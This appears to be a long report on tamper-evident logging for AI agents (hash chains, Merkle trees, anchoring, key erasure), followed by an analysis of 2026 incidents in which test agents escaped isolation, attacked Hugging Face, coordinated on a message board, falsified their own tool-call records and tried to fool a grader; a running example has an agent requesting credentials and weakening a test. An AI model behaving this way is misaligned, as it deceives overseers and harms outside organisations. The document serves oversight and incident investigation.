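An operator can keep approvals and provenance together by having every program that handles a request sign its contribution to a shared permission token. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the chain of signatures then proves both who authorized the action and how the request reached its destination. This works only if every program signs, which the operator can't always enforce when the programs come from different vendors.

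### Gaps in what the instruments capture

A provenance graph can include only events that reached the recording software. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, by the developer of AgentTrace, an open-source recorder for coding agents, explains the gaps in each common recording method. A hook receives only the events that the harness sends to it. A proxy, which sits between an agent and its tools, records only the requests that pass through it. A label on a function covers only that function. If the agent starts another program, all three methods may miss what that program does.

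A timeline with such gaps can still look complete. The AgentTrace developer therefore proposes labeling each important fact as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown. In the running example, "all tests pass" would be "observed" if the recorder captured the test command and its result, but only "inferred" if it took the statement from the agent's final message. LEDGER does something similar on a smaller scale. When it finds missing or unfamiliar rows in a transcript, it adds a note instead of silently skipping them.

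Some gaps in provenance records are deliberate, because detailed records take time and storage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists selective capture as one possible compromise, with full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But it is hard to decide in advance which actions are high-risk. Coding agents routinely open files, so a system that judged risk by the type of tool call might record only a summary of the request for the credentials file.

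Gaps in the records affect some conclusions more than others. If an operator claims that its agents requested no credentials in March, a single authentic record of such a request disproves the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the operator would have to show that its records captured every relevant action. Zhao argues that this requires a second record that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass, and that someone should check that every entry in each record has a match in the other.

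For file requests, the operating system's log of allowed and denied requests could serve as that second record. If a denied request appears there but not in the harness's log, either the harness failed to record it or a program the agent started made the request on its own. Comparing the logs cannot reveal an action that neither one covers.

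## Logs that cannot be changed without detection

Comparing an agent's log with a second record works only if nobody has altered either one since the run. An ordinary log file can't guarantee this, because anyone who can write to it can usually also change existing entries. Several terms for protected logs sound alike but refer to different guarantees.

An *append-only* log accepts new entries and offers no way to change or remove old ones. Software or hardware enforces this rule, so someone who bypasses the enforcement, for example by editing the disk directly, can still alter old entries. A *tamper-evident* log lets a reader detect a change afterwards, even if nothing prevented it. A *tamper-proof* log would make changes impossible, but no log on an ordinary computer is tamper-proof, since whoever controls the machine can erase its disk.

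A tamper-evident log can show that an entry is missing, but it cannot restore the content. If someone erases an agent's request for a credentials file, an investigator can read the request only if another copy exists.

### Hash chains

A single hash, the fixed-length fingerprint described earlier, can reveal a change to one record. A *hash chain* protects a whole sequence by including each fingerprint in the next one:

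$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The method assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Four entries from the running example would form this chain:

| Entry | Record | Stored value | Recomputed value if someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
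| 1 | The agent requests the credentials file | $h_1 = H(h_0, \text{record}_1)$ | Same |
| 2 | The system denies access | $h_2 = H(h_1, \text{record}_2)$ | Different, because the record changed |
| 3 | The agent edits the test | $h_3 = H(h_2, \text{record}_3)$ | Different, because $h_2$ changed |
| 4 | All tests pass | $h_4 = H(h_3, \text{record}_4)$ | Different, because $h_3$ changed |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "file not found", which makes the request look like a harmless mistake. A reader who recomputes the chain gets a value for $h_2$ that differs from the stored one. To hide the edit, the person would have to replace $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$.

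But replacing three hashes takes a tiny fraction of a second, so someone who controls the log can rewrite the whole chain, and the false version will pass every internal check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes entries 3 and 4, $h_1$ and $h_2$ remain correct, and the run appears to have stopped when the system denied access.

The remedy is to keep a recent value somewhere the person cannot reach. If an outside party holds the original $h_4$, a rewritten chain will end in a different value and a shortened chain will not contain $h_4$. Checking the log against this 32-byte value therefore detects changes to any entry up to that point.

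Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that auditors can replay a hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated a log. But the checker in their demonstration software takes only the log file as input, so it would accept a log whose last entries someone had deleted.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed the final event because each entry in this design stores the hash of the entry before it, so no entry covers the last one. A capable attacker could recompute the later hashes and escape detection at all ten positions, so the 90% detection rate applies only to attackers who don't do this.

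### Protecting entries made before a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that an attacker might capture after it had already recorded important events. Their method uses secret keys that change with every entry. The machine starts with a key $K_1$, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the machine computes an authentication code from the record and the current key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

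$$\text{tag}_i = \text{MAC}_{K_i}(\text{record}_i), \qquad K_{i+1} = F(K_i)$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint of an entry that only someone with the key can produce. The function $F$, which derives each key from the previous one, is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An attacker who captures the machine after entry 4 finds $K_5$ but can't recover $K_2$, so they can't produce a valid MAC for an altered entry 2. The trusted party can derive every key from $K_1$ and check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt the entries so that the attacker can't read the old ones.

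This property, called *forward integrity*, covers only entries made before the compromise. The attacker can derive $K_6$ and all later keys from $K_5$, so anything the machine writes from then on may be false. The attacker can also delete the most recent entries but cannot forge replacements, so the log appears to stop early.

The attacker tampering with an agent's log may be the agent itself. If the agent in the running example gained control of the recorder just before it edited the test, the entries for the credentials request and the refusal would still be trustworthy, but the later ones would not. An investigator might not know when the agent took control. The threat model in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* likewise assumes that nobody knows when the logging machine was compromised. The investigator would have to date the compromise from other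 evidence before deciding which entries to trust.

### Merkle trees

Checking a chain takes work in proportion to its length. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, point out that verifying one entry under Schneier and Kelsey's method requires deriving all the keys before it. With a plain hash chain, a reader who holds only the final value must recompute every hash from the entry being checked to the end.

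A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, the software first hashes each record to get $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$. It then computes

$$b_{12}=H(a_1,a_2), \qquad b_{34}=H(a_3,a_4), \qquad R=H(b_{12},b_{34})$$

The final value $R$, called the *root*, depends on all four records.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry belongs to the log with a given root. To prove that the log contains the request for the credentials file, the operator supplies the request, $a_2$ and $b_{34}$. An investigator hashes the request, combines the result first with $a_2$ and then with $b_{34}$, and compares the answer with $R$. The investigator does not need to see the other three records, which may contain private data.

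Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Real proofs may be larger because of how the software encodes them. For a log of 10,000 entries, Yağız and colleagues measured an average of 1,006 bytes in their format, while the 14 hashes themselves take up 448 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log begins with the same entries as an older one. Suppose an auditor saved $R$ when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies one hash, which covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the saved $R$ and checks that the result equals the new root. If anyone had changed the refusal in entry 2 after the auditor saved $R$, this check would fail. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof grows only with the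 logarithm of the log's length.

Merkle trees date from the 1980s, and Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted them to logs kept by a party that is not fully trusted. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with its earlier versions. Their version handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second. The proofs protect a log only if somebody requests them, so Crosby and Wallach stress the importance of auditing.

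The best-known use of the idea is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that it relies on the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach describe. If an issuer creates a false certificate for a bank, the bank can find it in the log. Public logs would not suit agent traces, because few operators could let the public read them. However, an operator can publish the root of a private log without revealing any of its entries.

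### Anchoring

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, one with the refused request and one without, and show them to different people. Each version would have its own root and valid proofs. Nobody can detect this *fork* from a single version, so readers have to compare roots, or the operator has to commit to one root in advance.

*Anchoring* means placing a root where the operator cannot later change it. In the Flight Recorder tests, a chain and a Merkle tree detected none of ten forks, while comparison with anchored roots detected all ten. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They record only each root and a link to the previous one on the ledger.

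Events recorded since the last anchor can still be changed without detection. Anchoring more often shortens this gap but costs more. For an agent that produces one event per second, anchoring every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring every 1,000 events would cut both costs by a factor of ten and widen the gap to about 17 minutes. These estimates use the computation measured for each transaction on a test network, but the prices are assumed.

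Most operators probably do not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two organizations that trust the same intermediary. A blockchain has an advantage when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. A developer that expects questions from one known regulator could send that regulator a root hash every day.

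An operator can also delay anchoring until it has edited the log, so an outside party should check that the roots arrive on schedule.

### Logging systems for AI agents

Several groups applied these methods to AI systems in 2026. Their work includes the Agent Flight Recorder and the audit trails of Ojewale and colleagues. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system for people who run agents on their own computers. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Verifiable Conversation Transcript, a design for chatbot conversations.

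| System | Design | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | A hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events and roots on a blockchain | A median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| PunkGo | A Merkle tree kept by a separate program to which agents submit their actions | A median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, and about 400 actions per second |
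| LLM audit trails | A hash chain of model versions, deployments and human approvals | No measurements, though Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as "modest" |
| VCT | A hash chain for each branch of a conversation, Merkle trees above them and signatures from both user and server | 8.5 to 9.1 milliseconds for most updates with realistic text, and 0.9% more storage |

These delays are negligible compared with the seconds a model often takes to choose its next action. The Flight Recorder is slower on every hundredth event, when it builds a tree and prepares a transaction, but this takes only about 30 milliseconds and can run in the background. PunkGo's prototype has a more serious scaling problem. Its proofs stay small as the log grows, but the software loads every stored hash to produce each proof, and Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries.

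All the measurements come from prototypes on single machines, mostly with artificial data. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events in total. The results show that the cryptography adds little overhead, but not how often such a system would lose events or fail in daily use.

The systems also differ in how much of a run they record. The Flight Recorder has separate fields for the action that the model proposed, the verdict of any safety rule, the human approval, the action that ran and its effects. A rule that blocked the request for the credentials file would leave an entry with the request and the word "deny". Separate fields also make such events easier to find. In a simulated attack, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the right field returned only the relevant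 one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failure and wrote the queries, so an investigator who did not know what to look for would probably get worse results.

However, the Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that vendors' contracts may forbid customers to log it. In the running example, the log would preserve the refused request and the edit to the test but not the sentence "a looser test would also pass". The cryptography does not require leaving reasoning out, since software can hash it as easily as a tool call.

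The trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe records the circumstances around a run more than the run itself. It could show which model and standing instructions were in use when the agent weakened the test, and who had approved them. An investigator could learn from it that agents began to weaken tests the day after someone changed the instructions. Ojewale and colleagues caution that such a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

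### Conversations that branch

A simple chain works only if new entries are always added at the end, but chatbot users often edit an earlier prompt or ask for a new answer. If the software overwrites the old text, the chain breaks just as it would if someone had tampered with it.

VCT keeps the old text and starts a new branch. Each prompt and its answer form one record, which includes the hash of the record before it. Suppose the developer in the running example returns to the original request and adds "do not change the tests". The new request and its answer would link to the last record before the change, and the original exchange would remain as a separate branch. A Merkle tree combines the latest hash from every branch into a root for the conversation, and another tree combines the conversations into a root for the user's account. The user and the server both sign the account root, so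 neither can deny having accepted it.

Xing and colleagues define the permitted changes to the tree, such as adding a message or starting a branch, and have the server prove that each update is one of them. Ordinary consistency proofs would not work because they require every existing leaf to stay the same, and adding to a branch replaces its leaf. The user's devices exchange their signed account roots to detect a server that shows different histories to different devices.

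Even with signatures, VCT is an incomplete record of an agent's work. Each record holds one prompt and its answer, so the running example would produce a single record with the request and the message "all tests pass". The tool calls between them would be missing unless someone extended the format. VCT also discards any prompt that never receives a valid answer.

### Where the recorder sits

A protected log preserves whatever the recorder wrote, including mistakes and lies. In *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

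The kind of evidence a log provides depends on the recorder's position. If the agent can write to the log, the entries are testimony, the agent's own account of what it did. Entries are closer to observation when a separate system intercepts the agent's requests and receives the results directly from the tools. A useful test is whether the agent could have produced the same entry without the event happening.

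By this test, much of PunkGo's log is testimony, because an agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then submits a report with the exit code and hashes of the input and output. Zhang explains that PunkGo checks the report's format but not whether the hashes match real content. An agent could report a successful test run that never happened, and the Merkle tree would protect that report from undetected changes just as it protects true ones.

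An agent's own account of its work still has some value once it is logged, because the agent can't change it later without detection and an investigator can compare it with other evidence. For example, if the agent submitted a hash of its test output, the investigator could rerun the tests and check whether the new output has the same hash, provided that the tests give identical output every time.

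The Flight Recorder comes closer to observation because it intercepts tool calls before they reach the tools. But software on the same machine as the agent may not be separate enough from it, because a coding agent often runs commands with the user's own permissions, which may allow it to change the user's log files. An operator can reduce this risk by sending each entry to another machine as soon as the event occurs, through an account that can add entries but not change them. If the agent later takes control of the first machine, it cannot alter the entries already sent.

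An operator may still be able to change a log that the agent cannot. PunkGo is meant to protect users from their agents, and Zhang states that it offers no defense against someone with full administrative control of the computer. Such a person could stop the program, change the stored events and rebuild the tree. An investigator who suspects the operator needs roots that the operator has already given to someone else.

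### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log can fail as evidence in ways that call for different remedies.

| Property | Meaning | Failure in the running example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them | Someone changes "permission denied" to "file not found" | A hash chain or Merkle tree, with a recent value held elsewhere |
| Completeness | Every relevant event has an entry | The request for the credentials file never reaches the recorder | A second record that the agent cannot bypass |
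| Truth at entry | Each entry was accurate when the recorder wrote it | The log contains a test result that the agent made up | A recorder that receives results directly from the tools |

Hashes can only reveal changes to entries that were recorded. If the entries are numbered, removing one later leaves a gap, but an event that never received a number leaves none. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness, the guarantee that every event is recorded, from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could eventually help by proving that the program between the agent and its tools is an unmodified, published version. An investigator could then check that the operator had not switched off the recording, although an action that reached a tool by another route would still be missing from the log.

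A designer may also define "complete" narrowly. PunkGo guarantees an entry for every action that the agent has permission to take and enough budget left to perform. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, including five forbidden changes to system files. PunkGo recorded the other 15 and left no trace of the five, which Zhang counts as correct behavior. If the operator in the running example had forbidden changes to tests, such a log would omit a refused edit and still be complete by its designer's definition.

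Zhang argues that the budget already limits repeated attempts at forbidden actions, and mentions that an operator could log refusals. That option is essential for anyone who wants to know what an agent attempted. PunkGo already records one kind of stopped action. If the operator requires a person to approve changes to tests, the log keeps the agent's request even when the person rejects it.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

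Agents' records often contain personal data that the operator may have to erase, but a hash chain seems to rule out deletion. If the operator removes record 2, nobody can recompute $h_2$, so an authorized deletion looks like tampering.

The solution is to put only a fingerprint in the chain and keep the content elsewhere in encrypted form:

1. The recorder picks a long random number $s_i$, called a *salt*, and computes a fingerprint $c_i = H(s_i, \text{record}_i)$.
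2. It adds the fingerprint to the chain, so that $h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)$.
3. It encrypts the record and the salt with a key $k_i$ and stores them outside the chain.
4. When the time comes to erase the record, the operator destroys every copy of $k_i$.

The chain still passes its checks after the erasure because the checks use $c_i$, not the record. Destroying a key is also more practical than finding every copy of the content, since encrypted copies may remain in backups or on write-once storage. It does not affect unencrypted copies, such as a transcript someone pasted into an email.

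The salt prevents anyone from recovering the content by hashing guesses and comparing them with the fingerprint. The Flight Recorder computes its fingerprints directly from the unencrypted content, so predictable content might still be recoverable this way after erasure. Zhang proposes hashing the encrypted version instead, which also prevents guessing once the key is gone, but has not yet built this into PunkGo.

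How a system generates its keys can also undermine erasure. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each event from a key for the whole batch, so during an audit the operator can hand over the keys to three events and reveal nothing about the others. But deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy the batch key or re-encrypt the surviving material.

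Destroying a batch key has the same problem, because the system derives every batch key from a single master secret. As long as that secret exists, someone could use it to recreate the key. Independent random keys for each record avoid this problem, and a million 32-byte keys take up only about 32 megabytes.

Suppose the operator erases the agent's request for the credentials file in this way. An investigator can still establish that a record existed at that point in the run and that nobody has changed the records before and after it. If the operator left basic labels unencrypted, as the Flight Recorder does, the investigator also learns the time and the name of the tool. If the next entry still reads "permission denied", it shows, with those labels, that the agent tried to use a file tool and failed.

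The file's path is permanently lost, along with the evidence that the file held credentials. The investigator can't recover the path from the fingerprint, and can't use the fingerprint to authenticate a copy that turns up later unless someone kept the salt. If the operator also erased the agent's reasoning, the evidence of why the agent made the request is lost too.

The chain cannot show whether an erasure was justified. An operator who wanted to hide an embarrassing request could destroy its key and call this routine deletion. VCT marks a deleted conversation with a new hash computed from the old root and the time of deletion. This proves that the deletion took place but does not record why. A better practice is to add a redaction record stating the reason to the chain before destroying the key. The operator could still lie in that record, but could not change it later without detection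 once someone outside holds a later root.

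## What investigators could establish in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and AISI. Both had transcripts of the agents' runs, so investigators could establish most of what the agents did and a good deal about why. In the OpenAI case, gaps remained because machines crashed and restarted, searches missed relevant transcripts, and agents falsified parts of their own records. Ordinary cleanup, such as masking or summarizing, caused few gaps by comparison.

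### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they all had access to the same internal store of software packages. Agents had used the store as a message board since May. OpenAI then replaced the store with a clean copy, and on July 8 agents started a new board there. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

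The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package store and found working, publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. They then ran their own commands on the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit the calculated flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. But OpenAI had set up no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the calculated flags would have passed.

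The agents were therefore searching Hugging Face's private data for clues about how the grader worked. Nobody could have learned this from the attack alone. An investigator who saw only an intruder downloading private files about cybersecurity tests would reasonably have concluded that it was looking for the answers.

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. They had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader's code or in access to the grader, and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Both descriptions therefore have support. The ranking of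 motives is less certain, because the reviewers had no time to check the labels closely and an agent might have wanted old transcripts to see how the grader had judged them.

### The terms of the outside review

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI limited what they could find out and publish.

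| Term of the review | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13 | The review left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| The parties agreed on seven questions | The review did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked |
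| The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems | They had to request each set of records and ask how OpenAI had selected it |
| The reviewers could not use the internal research model | They could not rerun it with something changed to test why it acted as it did |
| OpenAI could redact any non-public information | They could quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 |

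OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of experiment that Järviniemi and colleagues ran on Mythos 5 after the AISI incident.

The published review handles redaction better than most logging software does. According to its first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Many of these notes give the subject of the missing material and the reason for removing it, usually intellectual property. Special brackets mark reasoning that the reviewers had to paraphrase. A reader judging an agent's intent still has to trust the paraphrase, even though small differences in wording can matter a lot to that judgment.

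Wijk and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. They knew their review might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their factual claims.

Some politicians argued that disclosure should not depend on a company's goodwill. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. OpenAI decided how much of the record the reviewers saw. It eventually gave them generous access, but their first two drafts used a much smaller part of the record.

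### From selected transcripts to a fuller set

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The reviewers received the full contents of the message board only on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

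On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each of the 15. They found the agent for only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

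For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and shared every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved that was dated July 7 to 13 and contained the board's address. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300, not counting duplicates. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the reviewers' AI analysts found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

This test compared two separate records of the same events, as Zhao recommends for checking completeness. It could not detect a missing transcript if the agent had never posted.

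With the fuller set, the reviewers could now trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and see what the agent had been trying to do. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was the name of an agent that was directing many of the others, though they had previously thought it meant a stage of some project. They also discovered that agents had falsified records of their own tool calls. If the reviewers had published after the second visit, readers would not have learned of this.

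A new search probably contributed to the discovery, along with the larger set of transcripts. On the third visit, the reviewers added a search specifically for tampering, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. They eventually found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. If the rate was similar in the first 285 transcripts, about 20 of them contained such calls, and the reviewers had the evidence for more than a week before they noticed it.

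### Missing activity and missing times

The agents' containers sometimes restarted from an earlier state, and whatever an agent had done since that state was lost from both the transcript and the agent's memory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Two of the 100 messages in the final sample came from an agent whose work a reset had erased. The agent later saw these messages on the board and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

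Some transcripts also seem to end too early. In the same sample, three messages appeared on the board 30 minutes to three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript stopped. The reviewers concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but records of only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

A loss of this size would hardly affect conclusions about what hundreds of agents were doing, but it could easily hide a single important act. Some agents hoped to erase evidence that they had seen a flag they should not have by causing a reset. The reviewers found no sign that any agent managed this during the period they studied, though they point out that a successful attempt would have erased its own evidence. They are still fairly confident that none did, because the agents discussed their many failed attempts on the board, which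 resets did not affect.

The transcripts contained the full text of each action but not when it happened, the reverse of the structure-only logs described earlier. OpenAI said it could not recover the times within the limits of the review, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the test could not measure errors in stretches where no agent had seen the time. The order of events within a busy hour is therefore less reliable than the overall sequence of the attack.

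### Falsified tool calls

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had interfered with the software that ran its commands, so that the transcript shows a false command or result for at least one tool call. The true number is probably higher, because the automatic search missed some known cases. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another.

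Tool calls are usually better evidence than an agent's reasoning, but in these transcripts the reverse was sometimes true. The agents were eager to falsify their actions but apparently had no interest in falsifying their chain of thought, where they openly described the tampering and celebrated when it worked. An investigator with only the tool calls might have mistaken an odd result for a software error.

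Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, so the agents may have learned that graders do not read it. They may also have inferred this from the ExploitGym paper. If the first explanation is right, the policy of keeping reasoning from graders preserved the evidence that exposed the tampering.

The falsification had limits that helped the investigators. An agent had to prepare it in visible steps, which remained in the transcript, and it could affect only later entries. Many agents wanted to remove earlier entries, but the reviewers found no case in which one succeeded. Some agents edited log files on their own machines, but this didn't change the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The earlier entries therefore stayed trustworthy, as they would in a log with forward integrity.

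This was a failure of truth at entry, so a hash chain would not have prevented it.

The reviewers cannot rule out more extensive falsification that went unnoticed, since successful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. They consider it unlikely because the techniques spread through the message board, where agents reported each advance. The reviewers would therefore expect to have seen some cases between a one-word test and a perfect forgery. They found none, though they did not search the board thoroughly for such reports.

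### Two claims about the logs

OpenAI also investigated attempts to tamper with records and reported that none it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues, who received transcripts from OpenAI, report that agents altered results in those transcripts. Whether these claims conflict depends on which logs OpenAI meant and what it meant by "affected".

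| What OpenAI may have meant | Can both claims be true? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attempts it observed were edits to log files on the agents' own machines | Yes | Agents did edit such files, without changing the transcripts |
| Graders and monitors read a different record from the one that the reviewers received | Yes | Neither report describes such a record |
| Nobody changed an entry after the recorder had written it | Yes | The reviewers found no successful change to an earlier entry |
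| Graders and monitors read the same transcripts, and every entry in them was accurate | No | At least 96 of the transcripts contain false entries |

Neither report settles which interpretation is correct. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. They guess that if OpenAI had used a model to grade transcripts, that model would have read transcripts like theirs, which makes the second interpretation less likely. Under the third, OpenAI's statement would be true but not very reassuring, since a grader that reads an unaltered record of a false result is still misled.

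For the ExploitGym runs, the part of the statement about graders may be true for the simpler reason that no grader read the transcripts. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitoring of reasoning had focused on staff who used its coding agents, not on research tests like these. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing what a grader or monitor would have received for the falsified call in one of the 96 transcripts.

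### Whom the agents tried to deceive

Both investigations concluded that the agents wanted to fool an automated grader. OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for attempts to deceive people and found only rare and weak examples. The clearest involved outsiders, as when one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Agents reasoned much more often about avoiding automatic security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI than about deceiving people.

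The agents' reasoning makes it very unlikely that the attack was an innocent mistake. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others called the attack unethical and joined it anyway, often because their task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. The search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human but did not, and only their reasoning could show that they had considered it.

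Of the explanations set out earlier, deception of an automated grader fits best, but it does not explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task. They did so because the results might help the other agents, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. These agents had unintended goals and hid their actions from a system they believed was checking for cheating, which meets part of the definition of scheming. However, the investigators found little evidence of a plan to mislead the people responsible for the agents.

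### AI analysts and safety filters

The reviewers could not have read the record themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person reading about 300 tokens a minute would need roughly seven working days to read one million. The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often through large groups of agents that managed one another, and spot-checked its findings. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

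The analysts' work was often poor. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described the malicious change labelled as diagnostics without making clear that the label was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analyst to look again, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

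GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. This weakens the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people more than it weakens the estimate of how complete the transcripts were. The estimate depends on matching messages to their authors, and OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of that test. The finding about deception depends on a search by a model that interpreted the agents' behavior charitably. Searching the same transcripts again with another company's model would be a useful check.

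The reviewers also had limited time with the raw record. They did some of their writing after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look up answers to questions about particular agents. In one case they could not confirm whether an agent had gone through with an experiment that would probably ruin its own run. In another, they had lost track of which agent had written a passage they quoted.

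Safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, meant to prevent cyberattacks, also interfered with the reviewers' work. The record of a cyberattack is full of working attack code, so a request to analyze it can look much like a request for help with an attack. The interference ended when OpenAI gave the reviewers access without the filters, which they call crucial.

Most attack victims have no such arrangement with an AI company. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. A filter that cannot tell investigators from attackers may delay the people who most urgently need to read the record.

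### What OpenAI kept and what it removed

OpenAI twice preserved material before removing it. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the package store, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The staff took the store offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new copy went into service the next day.

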